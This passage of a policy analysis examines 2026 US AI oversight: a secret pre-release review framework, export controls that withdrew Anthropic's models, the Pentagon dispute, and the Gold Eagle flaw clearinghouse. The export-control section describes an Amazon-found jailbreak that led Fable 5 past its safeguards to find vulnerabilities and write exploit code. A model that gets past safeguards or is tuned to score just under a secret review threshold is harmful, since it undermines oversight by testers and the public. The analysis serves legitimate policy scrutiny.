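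The limit on employees is also ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some access to their model while the government examined it. That would be a large concession, because companies use unreleased models in their own work. But the limit may instead apply to government employees, which fits the order better because it requires protection against insider risk when the government has a model.

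The preference for nearly finished models also has a drawback. Their test results are more likely to apply to the released version than results from an early one. But if testers find a serious problem, the developer has to fix it just before launch, when a delay is most expensive and the pressure to dispute the finding is greatest.

### The refusal to release it

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, but screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused it, withholding all 30 records (60 pages) it had found.

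Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of records that accompanied the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying the trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld these messages because the names came from confidential customer lists.

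The dates show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. In the joint choice of partners, it seems that the company submits a list of customers and the government approves names on it. That is a lot to infer from a one-line description, and some of the messages may concern the separate limits that the government placed on Anthropic and OpenAI during the summer.

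The remaining record, a draft executive order from 24 May, is the only document the government offered when asked for the scheme's legal basis. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration had no legal authority at all for the scheme. That objection is weak for testing, because officials hardly need a statute to accept a company's offer of access. It is much stronger if officials are deciding which customers may have a product and the company can't realistically refuse.

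The government withheld the framework mainly on national security grounds, but that exemption protects only classified information. In early August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish by telling Axios that "unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast" things to everyone, which suggests the framework was unclassified at the time. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken loosely. The government also relied on CISA 2015, the law protecting shared threat information, and on exemptions for confidential business information and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

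### The argument over secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep the test secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, perhaps by accident, since models learn from text on the internet. The score would then be a poor measure of how a model handles unfamiliar software. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Attackers could use published results to identify models worth stealing, and a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for them.

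None of these reasons covers the ordinary rules of the process, such as how a company applies, who reviews the model and what happens at the end. A tax authority can publish its audit rules without revealing how it picks returns. The seven pages may mix the rules with sensitive details. The government says it cannot reasonably separate out any part for release, and nobody outside the government can check that claim.

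The critics mostly want the rules published. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that Congress needs the framework while it writes its own rules for frontier AI. Senators had already proposed a sensible compromise in August, when Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy, with a classified annex if necessary.

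Secrecy also creates practical problems for companies. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit, a witness for Legion, a company that builds on other firms' models, said the government could suspend those models "under criteria I cannot read". The witness described the missing information as material to day-to-day business decisions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported concern that firms outside the briefing might not join a voluntary review they know so little about.

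Stan (2026) makes a related complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. The classified threshold may add to their advantage, because a large developer that submits several models a year can learn roughly where the threshold lies from the answers, while a start-up with one model has no other results to compare. Secrecy therefore does least to prevent gaming by large developers, which are best placed to do it.

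### What the order leaves open

Section 3 has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the government and a developer over what a model can do. If the NSA concluded on day 30 that a model could break into power companies' control systems and the developer disagreed, officials would not have to reach a verdict, the developer would not have to wait for one, and neither side could appeal. Under the text alone, the developer could give the model to its partners. In practice, the government might threaten to use export controls, so the result would depend on bargaining that the order does not govern.

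A model can also become more dangerous after its review. Developers keep training their models, and a model with better tools or more time to work can do things it could not do in the test. The order does not require a second review or define when a changed model counts as a new one. CAISI's access after release could help, but only for companies that have signed agreements, and CAISI cannot require them to change anything.

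The framework reportedly covers only closed models, yet testing before release matters more for open-weight ones. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their makers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. "China doesn't care about that," someone familiar with the talks told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But this doesn't explain leaving out American open models, whose developers might well volunteer. Some of these developers would rather be included, according to Nolan, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, sees a burden for closed-model developers too. He wrote that covering only closed models "concentrates the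 uncertainty" on a few companies, TechCentral.ie reported.

Several smaller questions also lack a public answer:

- **Use inside the company.** The 30 days depend on a planned release to partners, so a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without any review.
- **Disputes over partners.** The order tells developers and officials to collaborate on choosing them but not who prevails if they disagree.
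- **Foreign governments.** Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain, whose institute tests some of the same models.
- **Accidents before release.** Axios reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm.

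## Export controls and pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that made testing voluntary, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. Officials were still drafting the testing framework, so they had no agreed procedure for either case.

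### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that the company apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models.

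The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Passport checks at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because many people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, warns that such a control can extend to requests passed on by internal tools and automated agents. For example, a Chicago bank that had built Fable 5 into its coding tools would have needed to know which of its programmers were foreign.

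Officials may have meant to block Fable 5 for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they used export law because it was available. The best evidence is two remarks an official made to Axios at the time, neither of them specifically about foreigners. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had hardened its own defences.

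### How using a model can become an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Showing controlled designs to someone in the United States who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule is how the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff inside the United States.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on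 emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Anthropic hosts the model, so users send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the server. For this to be an export, something controlled has to pass to the user, and it's hard to say what that would be.

BIS had taken the opposite view for years. It advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS does not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security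 Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could answer that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein's argument seems better: some answers may themselves be controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the whole model. Anthropic needed a licence even to let a Canadian accountant use it to fix a spreadsheet, although the regulation on military intelligence is aimed at countries such as China and Russia.

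The legal case was therefore strongest for the few foreign employees who handle the weights and much weaker for millions of ordinary users. No court decided the question in this dispute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

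### The evidence from Amazon

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein relays the administration's side as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

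Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is everyday work for defenders. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

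Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could repeat the test fairly easily, and the company reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government. Officials have been less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing centre.

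The comparison with weaker models doesn't remove the concern, because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If one group got past the safeguards within days and reached something harmless, another might reach something harmful. Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to also block a wide range of probably harmless work, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only that work. By 30 June nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attacks.

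Based on the public evidence, this jailbreak was minor and a worldwide ban was disproportionate. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, but Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from them.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's paraphrase, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers considered the old safeguards strong, even though the department had supposedly issued its order because they were weak.

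On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 came back the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

The company had meanwhile promised a good deal. It would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores four things:

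- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

With such a scale, officials and Anthropic could at least have used the same criteria when they disagreed on 12 June. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure.

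Anthropic described the jailbreak as harmless, so blocking it cannot have made the public much safer. The government seems to have gained more from the promises. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* likewise describes the reversal as following the promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

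### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change in a post as "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

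OpenAI cooperated without much enthusiasm. It called the limit a "short-term step" and did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

This went further than Executive Order 14409, which gives officials no say over when a company extends a model's release from trusted partners to the public, the step OpenAI delayed. OpenAI could have refused in theory, but it had just seen Fable 5 become unavailable.

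### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began insisting on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

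On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said the Pentagon would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

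The Pentagon relied on two statutes that courts review separately, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, winning one and losing the other.

In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused section 3252, a procurement law. The government's whole rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that the government could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct, because the Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic essential and had kept negotiating with it after the designation.

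On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in the department's information systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a contained financial loss to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

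These decisions only partly conflict. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the much wider penalties, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit case concerned the Pentagon's own systems. But the courts reached opposite conclusions on Anthropic's argument, made in both cases, that officials had violated the Constitution.

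Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier of critical technology created uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses. That control was weak, since Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither enforce its terms technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon was entitled to refuse a contract with such a clause, but the clause doesn't make Anthropic a saboteur. The industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what may count as a supply-chain risk.

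Neither case appears to be over. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its own decision (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

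### Whether the dispute influenced Commerce

Hegseth encouraged the suspicion that the June order continued this fight by welcoming the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Lin later found that officials had wanted in February and March to make a public example of Anthropic, though the ruling did not concern the export order.

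The strongest evidence against the suspicion that officials were singling Anthropic out is OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6, which *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats as settling the question. In addition, the complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and other parts of the government were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

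The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order after it. But if officials are telling the truth, they also made a request to Anthropic, which refused, and that would explain much of the difference.

Kessler testified that the order went through no interagency review, so the Pentagon had no formal part in it and no other department had a formal chance to ask why a jailbreak of this kind called for a worldwide ban. The earlier dispute probably didn't cause the order, but it may have made officials quicker to use coercive measures. There is no public record of their deliberations that would settle the question.

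### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics on the left and right argue that AI developers now need government permission to sell new products, as drug companies do, but lack the protections drug companies have. The Food and Drug Administration must apply published standards when it decides whether to approve a medicine, and a company it turns down can go to court. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the situation for AI developers a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one.

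The two cases have some of the usual features of licensing:

| Feature | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission | Yes, to serve foreign users | No, only a request |
| Permission before release | No, the order came three days after | In practice, for the general launch |
| Published standard | No | No |
| Deadline for a decision | No | No |
| Penalty for going ahead | Yes, under export law | None stated |
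| Appeal | Narrow | No order to appeal |

Officials have little statutory authority for a general licensing system. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order invokes no statute, and argues that Trump could not lawfully have used it to require licences. That leaves export law, which does not cover an American using a model at home. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans on 13 June. The government's power over the domestic market therefore depended on Anthropic's lack of nationality checks, and developers now have a strong reason to build them. Export controls would still cut developers off from foreign customers, and that threat may be enough to make them comply.

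The administration's defenders regard its actions as an ordinary use of existing powers in an emergency. Sacks presented the export control as a last resort against a company that would not act. Kessler told Congress that the June order remains the framework and that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal theory but finds a factual basis in the public record for concern about foreign military intelligence. It also notes that BIS could write more precise controls later. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly.

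These are fair defences of the Fable 5 order, at least if officials believed what Sacks said. They don't justify calling the June order's process "voluntary", because a developer that declines to take part has to consider that the government may restrict its model. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that the industry had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer ignores the process.

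The order's disclaimer of licensing leaves export powers untouched, so the Center for American Progress goes too far in seeing a "stark contradiction". Foreign access was literally subject to licensing between 12 and 30 June. Otherwise, officials have something more like an informal veto. This is in one respect worse for companies than licensing, because an applicant who meets a licensing standard can insist on approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, so it objects to the procedure more than the power.

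### How much time the limits buy

Limits on an American model matter less once anyone can download an equally capable one. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-source and foreign models were four to seven months behind the leading American ones. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two and a half weeks, or between a twelfth and a seventh of that lead. Clearance for GPT-5.6 took 12 days.

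The lead also shrinks while Washington keeps an American model off the market, because Chinese developers continue their work. Counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the British estimate implies that open or foreign models of similar skill would arrive between early August and early November 2026. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same calculation gives a date between October 2026 and January 2027. These dates are rough because the gap varies by task. If Anthropic's tests are right, there was no gap for the behaviour in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, did the same work.

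A short delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it well, but the June order took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find flaws. Some US organisations got it back only after two weeks, though the partners could presumably use older models in the meantime. Even with the best tools, two and a half weeks is little time to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it, because organisations typically need about three months just to install a patch.

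A longer limit on foreign access might slow distillation and so widen the lead a little. It would also push foreign customers towards Chinese models, a result that RANE counts among the main risks of the policy. By the British estimate, attackers could download a model as good as the restricted American one after about seven months, and could remove any safeguards it had. Keeping the American model off the market beyond that point would mostly inconvenience its customers.

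## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse for AI-found software flaws

Keeping a powerful AI model off the market gives defenders time to repair software flaws, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is the administration's main attempt to speed up those repairs. In Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as utilities and banks. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and validate flaws, decide which to repair first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

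The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. Officials had set it up with "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it received no new money. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the clearinghouse is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named which agency would run it day to day.

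McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026), a law firm's note from around the launch, describes the clearinghouse as closed to the public, with unclear rules on who may use it. WaterISAC, a threat-sharing group for water utilities, told its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part and that they could apply by email to join directly.

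### How Gold Eagle connects to VINCE

Gold Eagle relies on an older platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, uses VINCE to manage disclosure cases that involve several parties. CISA sponsors the platform, and anyone can report a flaw to the centre with or without an account, according to CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE*.

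Public accounts disagree about where VINCE comes in the process. Cybersecurity Dive calls it the intake mechanism for Gold Eagle. At the launch briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described an intake platform that the institute had helped build, followed by VINCE as the coordination hub. CISA's August description, as reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), fits Cairncross's version better. In that description, Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE.

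CISA also tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE directly, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. So Gold Eagle probably filters the bulk output of AI tools before it reaches VINCE. It does not handle break-ins, which victims should report through existing incident channels.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a small open-source library reads compressed image files. Two volunteers maintain it, and 300 products contain a copy, including a hospital's scan viewer and a bank's app for depositing cheques. The bank's security team wants to run a frontier model on the library's code.

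The team would presumably tell Gold Eagle what it plans to scan before starting, so that a power company doesn't pay to scan the same library. This wouldn't stop a student or a criminal group elsewhere from scanning the library too. Moussouris of Luta Security therefore expects only a narrow benefit, which is that participants will waste less computing power on the same targets.

The model finds that a malformed image makes the library overwrite part of the computer's memory. The bank must decide whether to tell Gold Eagle. Its lawyers may object, and it could write to the two volunteers instead. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he doesn't think anyone will see the clearinghouse as the first place to go.

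If the bank does report the flaw, Gold Eagle has to check for duplicates. Three other participants may have found the same flaw using different images, so the four reports look unrelated. If the software misses the connection, the volunteers have to read all four. It may also merge reports of two different flaws, in which case the volunteers may fix only one. The CVE catalogue counts flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently, which is hard to judge before someone has worked out the fix.

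Validation is probably easier to automate, because Gold Eagle can run the malformed image through a copy of the library and see what happens. Lorenc thinks worries about this step are "probably a bit outdated", since organisations have learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Severity is harder to judge. *Found fast, fixed slow*, a CyberScoop opinion piece from HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes, reports that experienced reviewers frequently disagree with AI ratings because a model lacks information about how people use the software. Anthropic's reviewers usually agreed with Mythos Preview's ratings, so the problem may vary a good deal between models and projects.

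To rank the flaw, Gold Eagle then needs to know which products contain the library. Many companies don't know this about their own software. HackerOne proposes addressing this with software bills of materials, which are structured lists of a product's components. Without them, Gold Eagle might rank a flaw in an obscure library low because nobody has noticed that 300 products depend on it.

The report then becomes a case in VINCE, and CERT/CC contacts the volunteers once an analyst is free. Cybersecurity Dive warns that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst. The volunteers may then be busy, or suspicious of a message sent through the government, and Gold Eagle can't order them to act. It may be able to help, since a senior official said at the launch that a team of government and industry engineers would work on fixes. But somebody who knows the library still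 has to review the patch, because a careless one could break all 300 products.

If the volunteers publish the fix after six weeks, attackers can read the change in the public code the same day, when none of the 300 products has it. Each maker has to add the new version, test it and send out an update, which the hospital then has to install without interrupting patients' scans. Gold Eagle could help by warning the makers early. At the launch, its administrators were still creating a system to do this without leaks, which is difficult because staff at any of the 300 companies could leak the warning.

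### Volumes, timing and results

People already can't handle the volume of reports that each of these steps has to process. Moussouris counts 97 patched bugs, about 6% of Anthropic's valid reports. Moussouris also writes that the company's disclosure dashboard had been frozen at 27 fixes since 22 May, which would be under 2%, but doesn't explain the difference. Either figure leaves a backlog of about 1,500 reports from one company.

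The security firm Mandiant said in March that attackers began using flaws an average of seven days before the maker released a patch, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could raise that average a lot, so it doesn't describe a typical case. Many other attacks begin within a week of a flaw's publication, by CrowdSec's figures, while organisations typically take about three months to install a patch.

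Gold Eagle could in principle shorten delays by both software makers and their customers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has. The White House said in July that the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public count of reports, patches or repair times.

HackerOne's opinion piece recommends publishing the share of reports that prove valid, the time to patch, how widely people adopt the fixes, and which kinds of flaw recur. Moussouris also wants officials to measure repair rates from before the programme as a baseline. Outsiders could reconstruct part of that baseline from public CVE records, but not how long private reports waited before publication, which is the delay Gold Eagle is best placed to reduce.

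### Whether it works on the wrong problem

Moussouris and HackerOne both argue that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. HackerOne calls a clearinghouse a "backlog generator" if it finds more flaws without getting them fixed. Both sell services for handling vulnerability reports, so they have an interest in this view, but the figures for unpatched flaws support it.

Their worry has some basis in the order's text. Section 2(d) covers both discovery and repair, but under the next paragraph the White House budget office must look for grant money for people developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The order has no similar provision for repair. Moussouris suggests paying open-source maintainers directly and considering legal liability for commercial vendors that sell flawed software, neither of which a clearinghouse can do on its own.

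The argument for searching for more flaws is that attackers find some of them first, and nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. Mandiant's average suggests that attackers often find flaws before defenders do. It would therefore make sense for Gold Eagle to search software that hostile governments are likely to target, such as the control systems of water plants. Searching popular open-source code for another thousand flaws makes much less sense while Anthropic's 1,500 are still waiting to be fixed. Officials say that Gold Eagle's engineers will also fix flaws, and if they fix many, most of this criticism will no longer apply.

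### Whether enough people will take part

Gold Eagle can't force researchers to report flaws or software makers to fix them. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive, and most people will keep reporting directly to the software's maker. A clearinghouse that receives a small share of flaws can't produce a reliable national ranking.

Gold Eagle may not need to see most AI-found flaws. When a flaw affects one company's product, that company can handle the report alone, and sending it through Gold Eagle would only add delay. A flaw in the image library is different because no single maker can warn the other 299. Lorenc describes Gold Eagle as somewhere to go "when you know something needs national coordination". By that standard, a few hundred well-chosen reports a year could be a success, but the White House promised much more, with patching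 "at a speed and scale never seen before".

In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, calls the clearinghouse a way to "level the playing field", particularly for local governments and other small operators that can't find or assess flaws themselves. These organisations would mostly receive information, and Gold Eagle still needs larger companies to supply it.

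Mandatory reporting would bring in more flaws, but the same analysts would have to process them. Until there are more analysts, the voluntary rule probably does less harm than its critics suggest.

### Whether it has enough analysts

Moussouris says CERT/CC "is not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size." Neither the centre nor the administration has published a staffing figure. As a rough estimate, if Gold Eagle took on a tenth of the about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, and each analyst could complete ten cases a month, the work would need 13 full-time analysts. Half the flaws would need 65. The rate of ten a month is a guess, and a flaw in a library that 300 products use would take far longer than one that affects a single maker.

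Paul Ruggiero, a senior editor at the Software Engineering Institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use "automation and AI to analyze and prioritize reports" before they reach CERT/CC. This should help with finding duplicates and validating reports. It will help less with getting overworked volunteers to respond or rival manufacturers to agree on a publication date. Those tasks will take up a larger share of analysts' time as software takes over the rest, so the number of analysts will still limit how many cases Gold Eagle can finish.

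### The danger of storing unpatched flaws together

An intruder who broke into VINCE could steal details of many serious flaws that have no patch. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The worry is plausible, because CISA itself left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months, according to her Luta Security article. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

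This risk existed before Gold Eagle. VINCE already held details of unpatched flaws, as do large software makers, bug bounty companies and Anthropic. Recognising when several reports describe the same flaw also requires some central record. But a larger and better-known collection is a more attractive target, and Gold Eagle gives more people access to it.

Gold Eagle's administrators could limit the damage from a theft of its data by deleting the working demonstration of a flaw once the software's maker has it, keeping the list of affected products in a separate system, and showing each participant only the flaws in software that participant uses. These steps would not reassure a researcher who fears that the NSA, which the Treasury must consult under Section 2(d), might use a report for its own hacking.

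A clearinghouse is safer when it works quickly because it holds fewer unpatched flaws at any time. If Gold Eagle takes in 500 flaws a month and each waits one month for a patch, it holds about 500. If each waits six months, it holds about 3,000. The shortage of analysts therefore increases the security risk as well as causing delays.

### Overlap with industry projects

Gold Eagle overlaps with three industry projects that started at about the same time. In Moussouris's summary, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena "orchestrates findings", and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells the fix. States are acting too. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program for its own systems and critical infrastructure.

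Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive, "There's no need for the government to step in here." Stamos would rather restaff CISA, which already had this role, than have the Treasury supervise a new body. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, also asked why the government hadn't put the resources into existing structures. For the image library, overlap could be worse than having no coordinator, because the volunteers might hear about one flaw from four coordinators, each with its own deadline.

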